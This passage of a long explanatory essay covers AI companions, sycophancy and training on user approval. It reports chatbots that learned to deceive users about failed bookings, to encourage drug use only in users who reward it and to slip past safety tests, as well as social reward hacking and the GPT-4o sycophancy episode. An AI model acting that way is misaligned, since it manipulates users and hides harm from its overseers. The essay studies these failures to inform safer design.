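# Designing AI companions that support users' wellbeing instead of capturing it

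## AI companions, their users and the meaning of wellbeing

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines the term similarly and adds that the system need only appear to the user to care. A chatbot sold as a virtual girlfriend is therefore a companion, and so is a general assistant such as ChatGPT when someone uses it for emotional support during a divorce. Such systems can comfort people who have nobody else to talk to at the time. But their patience, warmth and constant availability can also take up users' time and deepen their attachment in ways that serve the product more than the user, and designers have to provide the comfort without causing this.

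### From ELIZA to the general assistant

People grew attached to chatbots long before chatbots worked well. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, retell the story to show that a machine can draw a social response without being highly intelligent or passing as human. Following research from the 1990s on how people treat computers, they name two conditions for this response. The machine must give social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and it must seem to be the source of its words rather than a channel for someone else's, as a telephone is.

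Replika and Character.AI turned this response into a product. Replika gives the user a companion, and its chief executive has described the appeal as having something "always there for you, that never criticises you". Character.AI hosts many characters. Kirk and colleagues report that by 2024 it was handling 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that its users stayed on average four times as long as ChatGPT's. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but this total does not distinguish people who formed a lasting bond with a companion from those who tried the app briefly.

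People also use general assistants as companions. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* describes a man named Trevor whose AI girlfriend runs on an ordinary $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. He calls her a "diet" girlfriend, lighter than the original.

Trevor's AI girlfriend keeps the same name and manner from one message to the next, although the underlying language model has no fixed character. A language model computes a likely continuation of the text it receives, and its apparent personality can shift with that text. Developers can keep the personality consistent by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of how the character talks. They can also prompt it by having the app put a description of the character (name, temperament, backstory) before the user's words, and the model continues in keeping with that description. The app sends the description again at each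 turn, along with the conversation so far. A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, leaves room for more shared history. To carry facts about the user from one conversation to the next, the app has to store them and insert them later.

A steady persona alone does not make a relationship. Kirk and colleagues take three marks of a close relationship from social psychology: each party's behaviour affects the other, replacing either party would change the relationship's character, and past exchanges shape later ones. Personalisation, which adapts replies to one user, strengthens the appearance of all three. If the system also carries out tasks, the user relies on it practically as well as emotionally. Kirk and colleagues' argument holds even if the machine feels nothing, because one-sided bonds between people already affect behaviour and wellbeing.

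### Who uses companions, and on which systems

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support differ several-fold, mostly because the survey questions differ. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Companionship was the least common use in Pew's full list, at 4%, compared with 42% for finding information (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from a chatbot (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, Pew Research Center, 2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites another national survey in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship,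 four times Pew's share.

The British figures are higher still, but they come from a broader question. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a survey of 2,028 adults. In it, 33% said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year; 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

Estimates vary even more for teenagers. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, reported in 2025 that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) repeats these figures.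 McClain and colleagues asked what teenagers do with chatbots, whereas Common Sense Media asked about companions as a category. A boy who chats with a cartoon villain for fun would be counted in the 72% but probably not in the 12%. The smaller figures are therefore a safer guide to emotional reliance.

Most emotional use takes place on general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a four-week trial that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to bond with it, began with the survey that AISI drew on. Among participants who reported any companionship use, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used systems built for companionship.

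A British survey of 2,000 adults found more use of AI companions than the figures above imply. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion at some time, with Replika and Character.AI given as examples in the question. Nearly a third of those people had done so only once or twice, but 44% did so at least weekly, which is about 9% of everyone surveyed. The figures above, 5% of a third of the population, come to less than 2%. The survey question was not restricted to emotional purposes, so role play and entertainment may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. General assistants still have a large role in the survey's results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users of language models turned to them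 for personal and emotional support.

Many of these users never went looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the way they become attached to the way a friendship forms at work. Someone asks for help with a tense email and vents about the colleague who will receive it, or drafts an apology and admits to feeling guilty about a quarrel. The reply is kind, and next time the person says more. Emotional support makes up only about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, by the companies' own reports, but 3% of billions of daily exchanges is still a large number. Shi and colleagues conclude that rules written only for companion apps protect a small share of the people affected. Design has the same problem, because a coding and writing assistant can also become a companion, whether or not its makers intend it.

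### What "good for the user" can mean

Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their own happiness or relationships. In a later Pew survey, reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. These answers are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as help, and researchers use "wellbeing" in at least three senses.

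The simplest sense of wellbeing is pleasure, meaning more good feeling and less bad, which psychologists call hedonic wellbeing. A more demanding sense is that a life is going well by the standards of the person living it. This overlaps with what Kirk and colleagues call eudaimonic, or meaning-seeking, wellbeing, but the two differ because a person can be satisfied with a life that offers little growth. The last sense comes from Basic Psychological Needs Theory, according to which people do well when they meet three needs. Competence is the experience of mastering things and being able to change one's circumstances. Autonomy is making choices that are authentically one's own, and relatedness is the experience of belonging and connecting with others.

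A companion can score well on one of these and badly on another. An hour of praise for an unfinished novel is pleasant, but it does nothing for the writer's competence if the second chapter needs cutting. It may also reduce relatedness if it replaces time with a writers' group.

An account of pleasure also needs to distinguish liking, the enjoyment an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but someone can open an app more and more often while enjoying it less and less. Time spent and return visits are evidence of wanting, so a company that treats them as evidence of benefit may be measuring a habit. Knox and colleagues make a related distinction between first-order and second-order agency, using the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the first desire and defeats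 the second. A companion that always grants immediate requests does the same to a user who has resolved to spend fewer nights on the phone.

### Socioaffective alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what it ought to do. Developers specify a goal for it (the reward function) and then give feedback on how well it meets that goal (the reward signal). To keep the problem tractable, much of this work assumes that the human's goals are stable and come from outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in a long relationship, which changes both what the user wants and how the user judges the replies. A companion could therefore earn better and better ratings while its user slowly adapted to it. They use the term socioaffective alignment for aligning a system while taking this mutual influence into account. They call its failure social reward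 hacking, the use of social cues to win short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas, one for each psychological need. The dilemma about competence is whether a companion should give people what they want now or challenge them when that would serve them better later, and how heavily the later benefit should count. One proposal is deliberate friction, such as a barrier that nudges users to attempt a task before the AI helps. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Kirk and colleagues partly answer it by saying that a companion may try to change a user's behaviour with evidence and sound argument if the user has sought this.

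Autonomy raises the question of where a user's own judgment ends and the system's influence begins. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a companion that knows its user well could help with hard choices or could make them without the user noticing. As the paper acknowledges, nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence.

For relatedness, the conflict is between bonds with AI and bonds with people. Steady support from a companion may ease loneliness, but it may also leave users out of practice at compromise, because the companion never requires any. Loneliness and poor relationships often come before strong attachment to an AI, so the people with the fewest friends may come to rely most on a companion and then see even less of others. The paper offers these ideas as a framework for asking questions and tests none of them.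 Much of the research it builds on comes from single sessions with a computer, which can show little about a bond that lasts for months.

### Support and capture

Support is help that the user benefits from and would endorse on reflection. Capture means holding a user's time, affection or beliefs in ways that serve the product but that the user does not benefit from or would not endorse on reflection.

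Suppose a user tells her companion that an old friend has asked her to dinner tomorrow, but that she would rather stay in and talk to it. The companion could reply, "I was hoping you'd say that. I get lonely when you're out, and nobody there knows you like I do." Or it could reply, "Happy to talk tonight. You told me last month you missed seeing her, though. What's putting you off?" Both replies are warm and draw on a shared history. The first is capture, because the companion claims a need in order to keep her at home and presents itself as the friend's rival. The second is support, because it reminds her of what she said she wanted and leaves the decision to her. Ordering her to go would not be support either, since the friend may have treated her badly or the user may just be tired.

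The test relies heavily on the user's judgement "on reflection", which is a weakness because a companion that has talked with her every night for a year has helped to form that judgement. Her approval is still evidence, but it needs checking against things the companion has less influence over, such as whether she still sees her friends and can get through a bad evening without the app.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion could leave a lonely man better off than he would be with no companion and still harm him, if its jealous remarks kept him from people whom a better design would have encouraged him to see. This test is strict, since one can nearly always imagine a better design, but it stops a company from defending every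 feature by arguing that users would otherwise be alone.

### Two maps from design to harm

Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, treat the harms of companions as a technological problem and trace them to choices that developers make. Iyer (2025), in *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*, lists the four they single out:

- Anthropomorphism: human-like qualities such as a custom voice or a visual avatar.
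- Sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. In this account developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the companion affirm whatever the user does, feels or thinks.
- Self-disclosure. The companion draws out personal confidences and answers them with an invented past of its own, because mutual disclosure is a main driver of intimacy between people.
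- Gamification, which covers small purchases and rewards for chatting every day.

They argue that these choices together foster emotional dependence and addictive use. Their remedies include a notice in the interface that the companion is no substitute for human contact, time limits, and screening for vulnerable users.

Knox and colleagues draw a larger map in three columns. The left column lists eight common causes, including commercial incentives, training that optimises for engagement, and the wish to make a character believable. The middle column lists traits of the companion, of which they analyse four at length and fourteen in less detail. The right column lists eleven kinds of harm, from lower emotional wellbeing and reduced autonomy to death. The table shows the four main traits and some of the links that Knox and colleagues propose.

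| Trait | Some proposed causes | Some proposed harms |
|---|---|---|
| No natural endpoint: the relationship can go on indefinitely | Software does not age; companies want to retain users | Guilt about leaving; less autonomy; less time and money |
| Vulnerability to product sunsetting: the company can withdraw or alter the companion | Commercial incentives; short product cycles | Grief; a sense of deception |
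| High attachment anxiety: neediness and jealousy towards the user's other relationships | Training for engagement; jealous lovers in the training data | Isolation; poorer human relationships |
| Propensity to engender protectiveness: displays of fear or suffering | Design for believability | Distress on the AI's behalf; reluctance to shut down a dangerous system |

Sycophancy is one of the fourteen traits, and Knox and colleagues distinguish it from a similar trait, unconditional amiability. An amiable companion always likes the user, but it can stay friendly while correcting a mistake or refusing a harmful request. A developer could therefore, in principle, reduce either warmth or agreement while keeping the other.

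The two maps differ in the strength of their claims. Raedler and colleagues argue that many of the observed harms were foreseeable and preventable. Knox and colleagues present every link as a hypothesis. They listed traits that their own team judged plausibly harmful, drawing candidates from science fiction as well as real incidents. Their map is therefore more useful for deciding which links to study than for establishing which ones are real.

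They also disagree about what causes sycophancy. Raedler and colleagues see it as a design choice made to increase engagement. Knox and colleagues agree that pursuing engagement makes it worse, but they point out that even carefully curated ratings from professional raters encourage it. If that is right, a company that isn't trying to increase engagement could still produce a sycophantic model by training it on the replies that people prefer.

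## The training objective: what rewarding approval and time teaches a companion

People's preferences can make a companion sycophantic through the way developers train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Developers start with a general language model and fine-tune it on examples of ideal replies. They then give it prompts, score its replies, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When the signal comes from people's judgements, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

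### How ratings become behaviour

People cannot score every reply during training, so developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements. Raters read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to give each reply a score. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters choose a reply that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects the mistake. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing reply scores about 0.4 higher.

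That preference is mild, but training can magnify it. The developers now adjust the chatbot to earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. Under the formula analysed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), this multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by 1.5 to the power β, where β is how hard the developers push for reward. If the chatbot used to agree half the time, it agrees 60% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 5, even if no rater wanted it to agree that often.

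The same pressure pushes a chatbot towards correcting users when corrections score higher than agreement. To see which is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer. For each one they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to repeat the user's error on the prompts where endorsing replies had the higher average, and more likely to be right on the others.

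Training on ratings does not always increase sycophancy, and on these questions it more often had the opposite effect. But these questions had known answers, while people mostly tell a companion about quarrels, plans and disappointments, where a rater has nothing to check a comforting reply against. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person is likely to believe any mistake in it. Users do this when they press the thumbs-up button in a chat app.

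Users seem to give lower ratings to a chatbot that is less willing to agree with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model with four sets of instructions: the task alone (the default), mild sycophancy, strong sycophancy, and an "objective" manner that put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was still right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default.

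Neither sycophantic version won more approval than the default, which already agreed with users a good deal, but reducing the flattery lowered approval. In a separate study of 198 people who received feedback on their emails, the final drafts were about equally good whichever version had helped. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, because their instructions changed both. If people disliked only how it was expressed, a companion with a warmer manner could close much of the approval gap without losing accuracy.

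### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe social reward hacking, in which a system earns its score by using social cues to shape what the user wants and perceives, at the cost of the user's long-term wellbeing. The score might come from a good rating, a longer conversation or a more personal disclosure.

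The definition does not require anyone to intend the result. If replies that hint at hurt feelings keep users talking, and the developers reward long conversations, training will make such replies more common even though nobody at the company wrote one. Warmth alone does not meet the definition, because a kind reply can earn a high rating and also help the user.

### When the system can change its judge

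Reward hacking is easiest to recognise when the true goal stays fixed. The owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor both before and after the robot breaks a vase, but a long relationship with a companion can change what its user wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the user could be in. A state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it as well as the world. The same action earns different scores depending on which of these functions is used to score it.

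Their example is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they arrive breaks even after the second theory and is ahead after the third, so its best strategy is to convert him. In the same way, months of praise from a companion could lead a user who once valued blunt friends to find blunt replies unkind.

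Judging a system only by the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. Judging only by the user's final preferences is worse, because the system can then do anything that leaves the user satisfied at the end. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF closest to this second approach, since raters choose between replies after reading them and the replies can sway the choice.

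Simply looking further ahead does not help either. A system trained only on the next moment has no incentive for slow persuasion, but it will favour clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. A longer horizon takes that loss into account but also gives slow persuasion time to work. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that users may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. One objective they propose allows only behaviour that every version of the user would prefer to having no system at all. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that test. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

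### An early experiment on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbots started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and were retrained on this feedback after each round. The conversations covered four situations: a user tempted by something harmful such as drugs, a user booking a ticket through a tool that fails without the user seeing it, a user unsure whether to try something risky, and a user with strong political views.

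Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement, told users that failed bookings had gone through, played down risks and agreed with extreme opinions. In the drug-use setting, the team then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot encouraged drug use by those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not explicitly call a user gullible.

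The attempted fixes were disappointing. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but made little difference to its behaviour. The team also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about its failures but talked users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in the trained models, and did not detect it at all when only 2% of users were gameable.

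This experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some users reward harm. It involved no real users, so it cannot show how many of them would do so, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The largest model the team tried, with 27 billion parameters, is also small by current standards. The first large case in a real product came the following spring, before Shapira and colleagues gave a general account of how such amplification works.

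### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

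The update combined several changes that had looked good individually, including better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

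OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people appeared to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' signals were positive. Those signals included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics were good.

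The company wrote this explanation of its own mistake within days and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The explanation describes a general drift towards agreement, with no sign of the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. Still, it shows that training on user approval can make a product used by hundreds of millions of people more agreeable, and that this change can look like an improvement in testing.

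### What companies earn from attachment

OpenAI withdrew a model that users had liked in trials. Whether a company selling companionship would do the same depends partly on how it makes money. In *Cruel companionship* (2025), Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps face an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Users come to feel less lonely, but those who recover and leave stop paying, while those who grow dependent bring in revenue and data. The title adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism", which describes an attachment to something that promises a better life but hinders it.

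Most companion apps are free to start and charge for extras such as romantic or sexual content, better conversation or a richer personality. Muldoon and Parke describe a loop of emotional upselling, in which the app deepens the user's attachment and then charges for the next level of it. Some users reported receiving unrequested voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending one felt "a bit intimate". The companion's memory gives users another reason to stay, because if they switch to a rival, they have to start again with a companion that doesn't know them. Memory can also make the companion more helpful, so the feature alone isn't enough to infer a company's motive.

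How a company makes money also affects which behaviour it has reason to reward. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power and brings in nothing directly, so the company needs users to renew but doesn't need them to talk for longer. Advertising brings in more money the longer users stay. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times that with advertising like social media's. An app that switched to advertising would have a much stronger reason to train its companion to keep users talking.

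Muldoon and Parke support their theory of incentives with user reports and marketing material, but they do not measure how often companies act on those incentives. They accept that making something users value can benefit both companies and users up to a point. They leave out general assistants, whose finances they consider markedly different. But Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation with general assistants too, even when a user would be better off with less of it.

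### Rewarding what users think later

One remedy is to ask the user to rate the reply again once its effects have had time to show. For example, a man might complain to his companion about his brother. Reply X says the brother is selfish and the man owes him nothing. Reply Y says the argument sounds painful and asks what the brother would say about it. The man rates X at 8 out of 10 and Y at 6. If he follows X, he and his brother are still not speaking a month later. Asked again then, he would rate X at 4 and Y at 7.

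Let w be the weight on the later rating and 1 − w the weight on the immediate one. X then scores 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w, and Y scores 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w. Y scores higher than X when w is above 0.4.

| Weight on the later rating | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (immediate ratings only) | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Asking the man later is therefore not enough if his later answer gets little weight. The calculation also assumes that his standards haven't changed. If a month of replies like X persuades him that his brother is worthless, he may still rate X at 8, and X then scores highest at every weight. Drop-outs cause a similar error, because a follow-up survey inside the app misses people who have stopped using it.

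Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. They trained one copy of a small model on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. Language models gave both sets of ratings. Then 200 people used the assistants to choose products that had to meet a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Straight afterwards, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the copy trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned whether their product met the requirement, they rated the first copy 2.65 and the second 3.71. As a measure of regret, the study recorded whether buyers chose to return the item, and 64% did with the first copy, compared with 23% with the second.

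By the same arithmetic as with the brothers, a weight of about 5% on the later rating would have been enough to favour the better assistant. This case is easy, however, because the outcome was a fact about a television and the participants learned it within the same session. To train a companion this way, developers would need a simulation that could predict how a month of advice affects a friendship.

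Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers optimise and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards the user's goals and better relationships, some of which psychologists already measure with validated questionnaires. The technical difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a later result. If a woman feels less lonely in June after 2,000 messages since March, a new job and a warm spring, developers can infer almost nothing from her score about the effect of any single reply. Immediate ratings arrive constantly and each applies to one reply, so training tends to return to them.

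Another approach relies on reflective endorsement, or what users want their wants to be. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls these meta-preferences and uses them as limits on training instead of as a score. The system tries to improve its estimate of the user's wellbeing within limits on how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs, whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values, and whether it may shape what she comes to care about. A user might say at the start that the companion must never talk her out of seeing friends. Such limits would block some of the worst strategies, but the problem that Carroll and colleagues identified also applies to the limits themselves. If they are fixed on the first day, they may hold back a user who has good reason to change them, but if she can revise them at any time, the companion can influence how she does so.

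Training for a longer horizon can also still reward engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on recommendations at Pinterest, approximates "long-term user value" by signals such as deeper sessions and return visits. Those may be reasonable measures for a site where people collect pictures, but in a companion they would reward dependence too, because return visits are evidence that users want the companion, not that it benefits them.

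### Paternalism and gaming

Any objective that sometimes overrules what a user wants in the moment is open to the objection that it is paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist someone's stated preferences to promote flourishing it has only inferred, and who has the standing to define flourishing: the individual, a community, an AI company or a democratic institution. It also asks who is accountable when a system built to improve people's lives fails them. A lonely man who enjoys his evenings with a companion could fairly object if a company decided he should be at a club instead.

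Anderson and colleagues answer the objection by letting users choose the mode and the role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The system would give a short reason whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it. They also point out that current training is not neutral, because rewarding immediate approval favours what users want now over what they may want later. Letting users choose meets the objection for people who ask for a coach, but it does less for those who never set out to have a companion and so would not think of changing its settings. The people most attached to an agreeable companion may also be the least likely to choose one that argues. For both groups, the default matters more than the optional mode, and it is harder to claim that they consented to it.

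The other objection is that a system can game a wellbeing score just as it can game a thumbs-up. A companion trained on a monthly loneliness questionnaire might make users less lonely, or it might persuade them that they were not lonely. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, but it shows that caring language alone does not protect users.

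Liang and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their method, the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant earns no reward for making things sound better than they are. This works best for outcomes that exist apart from the user's opinion, such as whether a product has a feature or whether two brothers are speaking again. For feelings, which the companion can influence directly, developers can keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. If the trained score rises while users see less of their friends, the score no longer measures what the developers wanted.

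## Warmth and human-like behaviour as sources of attachment

Language models have become friendlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same 100 prompts and scored their replies for relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites a bond through humour, simulated feeling, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training models on people's approval may be part of the reason, because people find this behaviour appealing when they first use a model. The paper also reports two trials, with 3,534 British adults, that measured how people respond to this behaviour over a month.

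### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People who answered on that same computer rated it higher than people who answered on a different computer or on paper, as though to spare its feelings, despite knowing it had none. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) treats such results as evidence that people automatically apply the habits of conversation, without first deciding whether a machine warrants them. Someone can therefore know that a companion is software and still feel rude closing the app in the middle of its story.

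People's politeness towards computers may depend on how new the machine is. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the original study and found that people no longer show this politeness to desktop computers. If novelty was the cause, politeness towards chatbots could fade too. That seems less likely with companions, because they give several social cues in every message and a desktop computer gives few. We can't settle this from the older experiments, because they mostly used single sessions with programs that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing.

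Anthropomorphism goes further than automatic politeness because it means attributing human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something that isn't human. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises a theory that people do this more when human traits come readily to mind, when they need to deal effectively with the thing, and when they lack close ties to other people. Psychologists have long known that viewers form one-sided bonds, called parasocial relationships, with fictional characters and television presenters, who don't answer them as an AI companion does.

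A chatbot's writing style seems to be a stronger cue of humanness than its appearance. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of a decision-making assistant, each with a human-like or machine-like photo, name and writing style. The fully human-like version seemed moderately more human than one with the same photo and name but machine-like writing. A company that removed the avatar but kept the chatty prose would probably leave the main cue in place. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that people can become over-attached to a chatbot that has no human-like voice or appearance.

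What people believe about a chatbot also changes how they talk to it. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Echo Chambers of One*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn describes telling one group that a chatbot was caring, another that it was manipulative and a third that it was just code. All three groups used the same model, but they talked to it differently, and its replies changed in response. People can also carry expectations over from one chatbot to another. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already used companions talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their impressions of it had begun to converge with those of their own companions. Making one product less human-like may therefore do little for people who already have a companion elsewhere.

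### Steering vectors and the design of the trials

Surveys of companion users cannot show whether warmth causes attachment, because people who want a bond may choose the warmest companions. A trial can assign warmth at random, but telling the model to be warm or cold controls warmth only imprecisely, and participants can override that instruction in conversation. The British trials used a steering vector instead.

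A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running. If *h* is the activations at the chosen layer and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues from *h* + λ*v* instead of *h*. The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the change. A positive value pushes the model towards a trait, a negative value pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

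To find the vector, the team assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely, without changing the model itself, Llama-3.1-70B. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the model more relationship-seeking as the vector's strength increased, and about equally coherent at every strength. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as talking like close friends, the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point out of ten, while the scores of models given only a prompt moved by about four points.

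The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults to match the British population by age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one dose, to either emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The three factors gave 20 combinations, so the researchers could estimate each factor's effect separately.

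A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. This helps show which effects need repeated contact. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so differences between the trials are weaker evidence than differences within either one.

### What happened over four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive doses) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding versions (the two negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people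 finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time.

The table gives average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, all on scales from 0 to 100.
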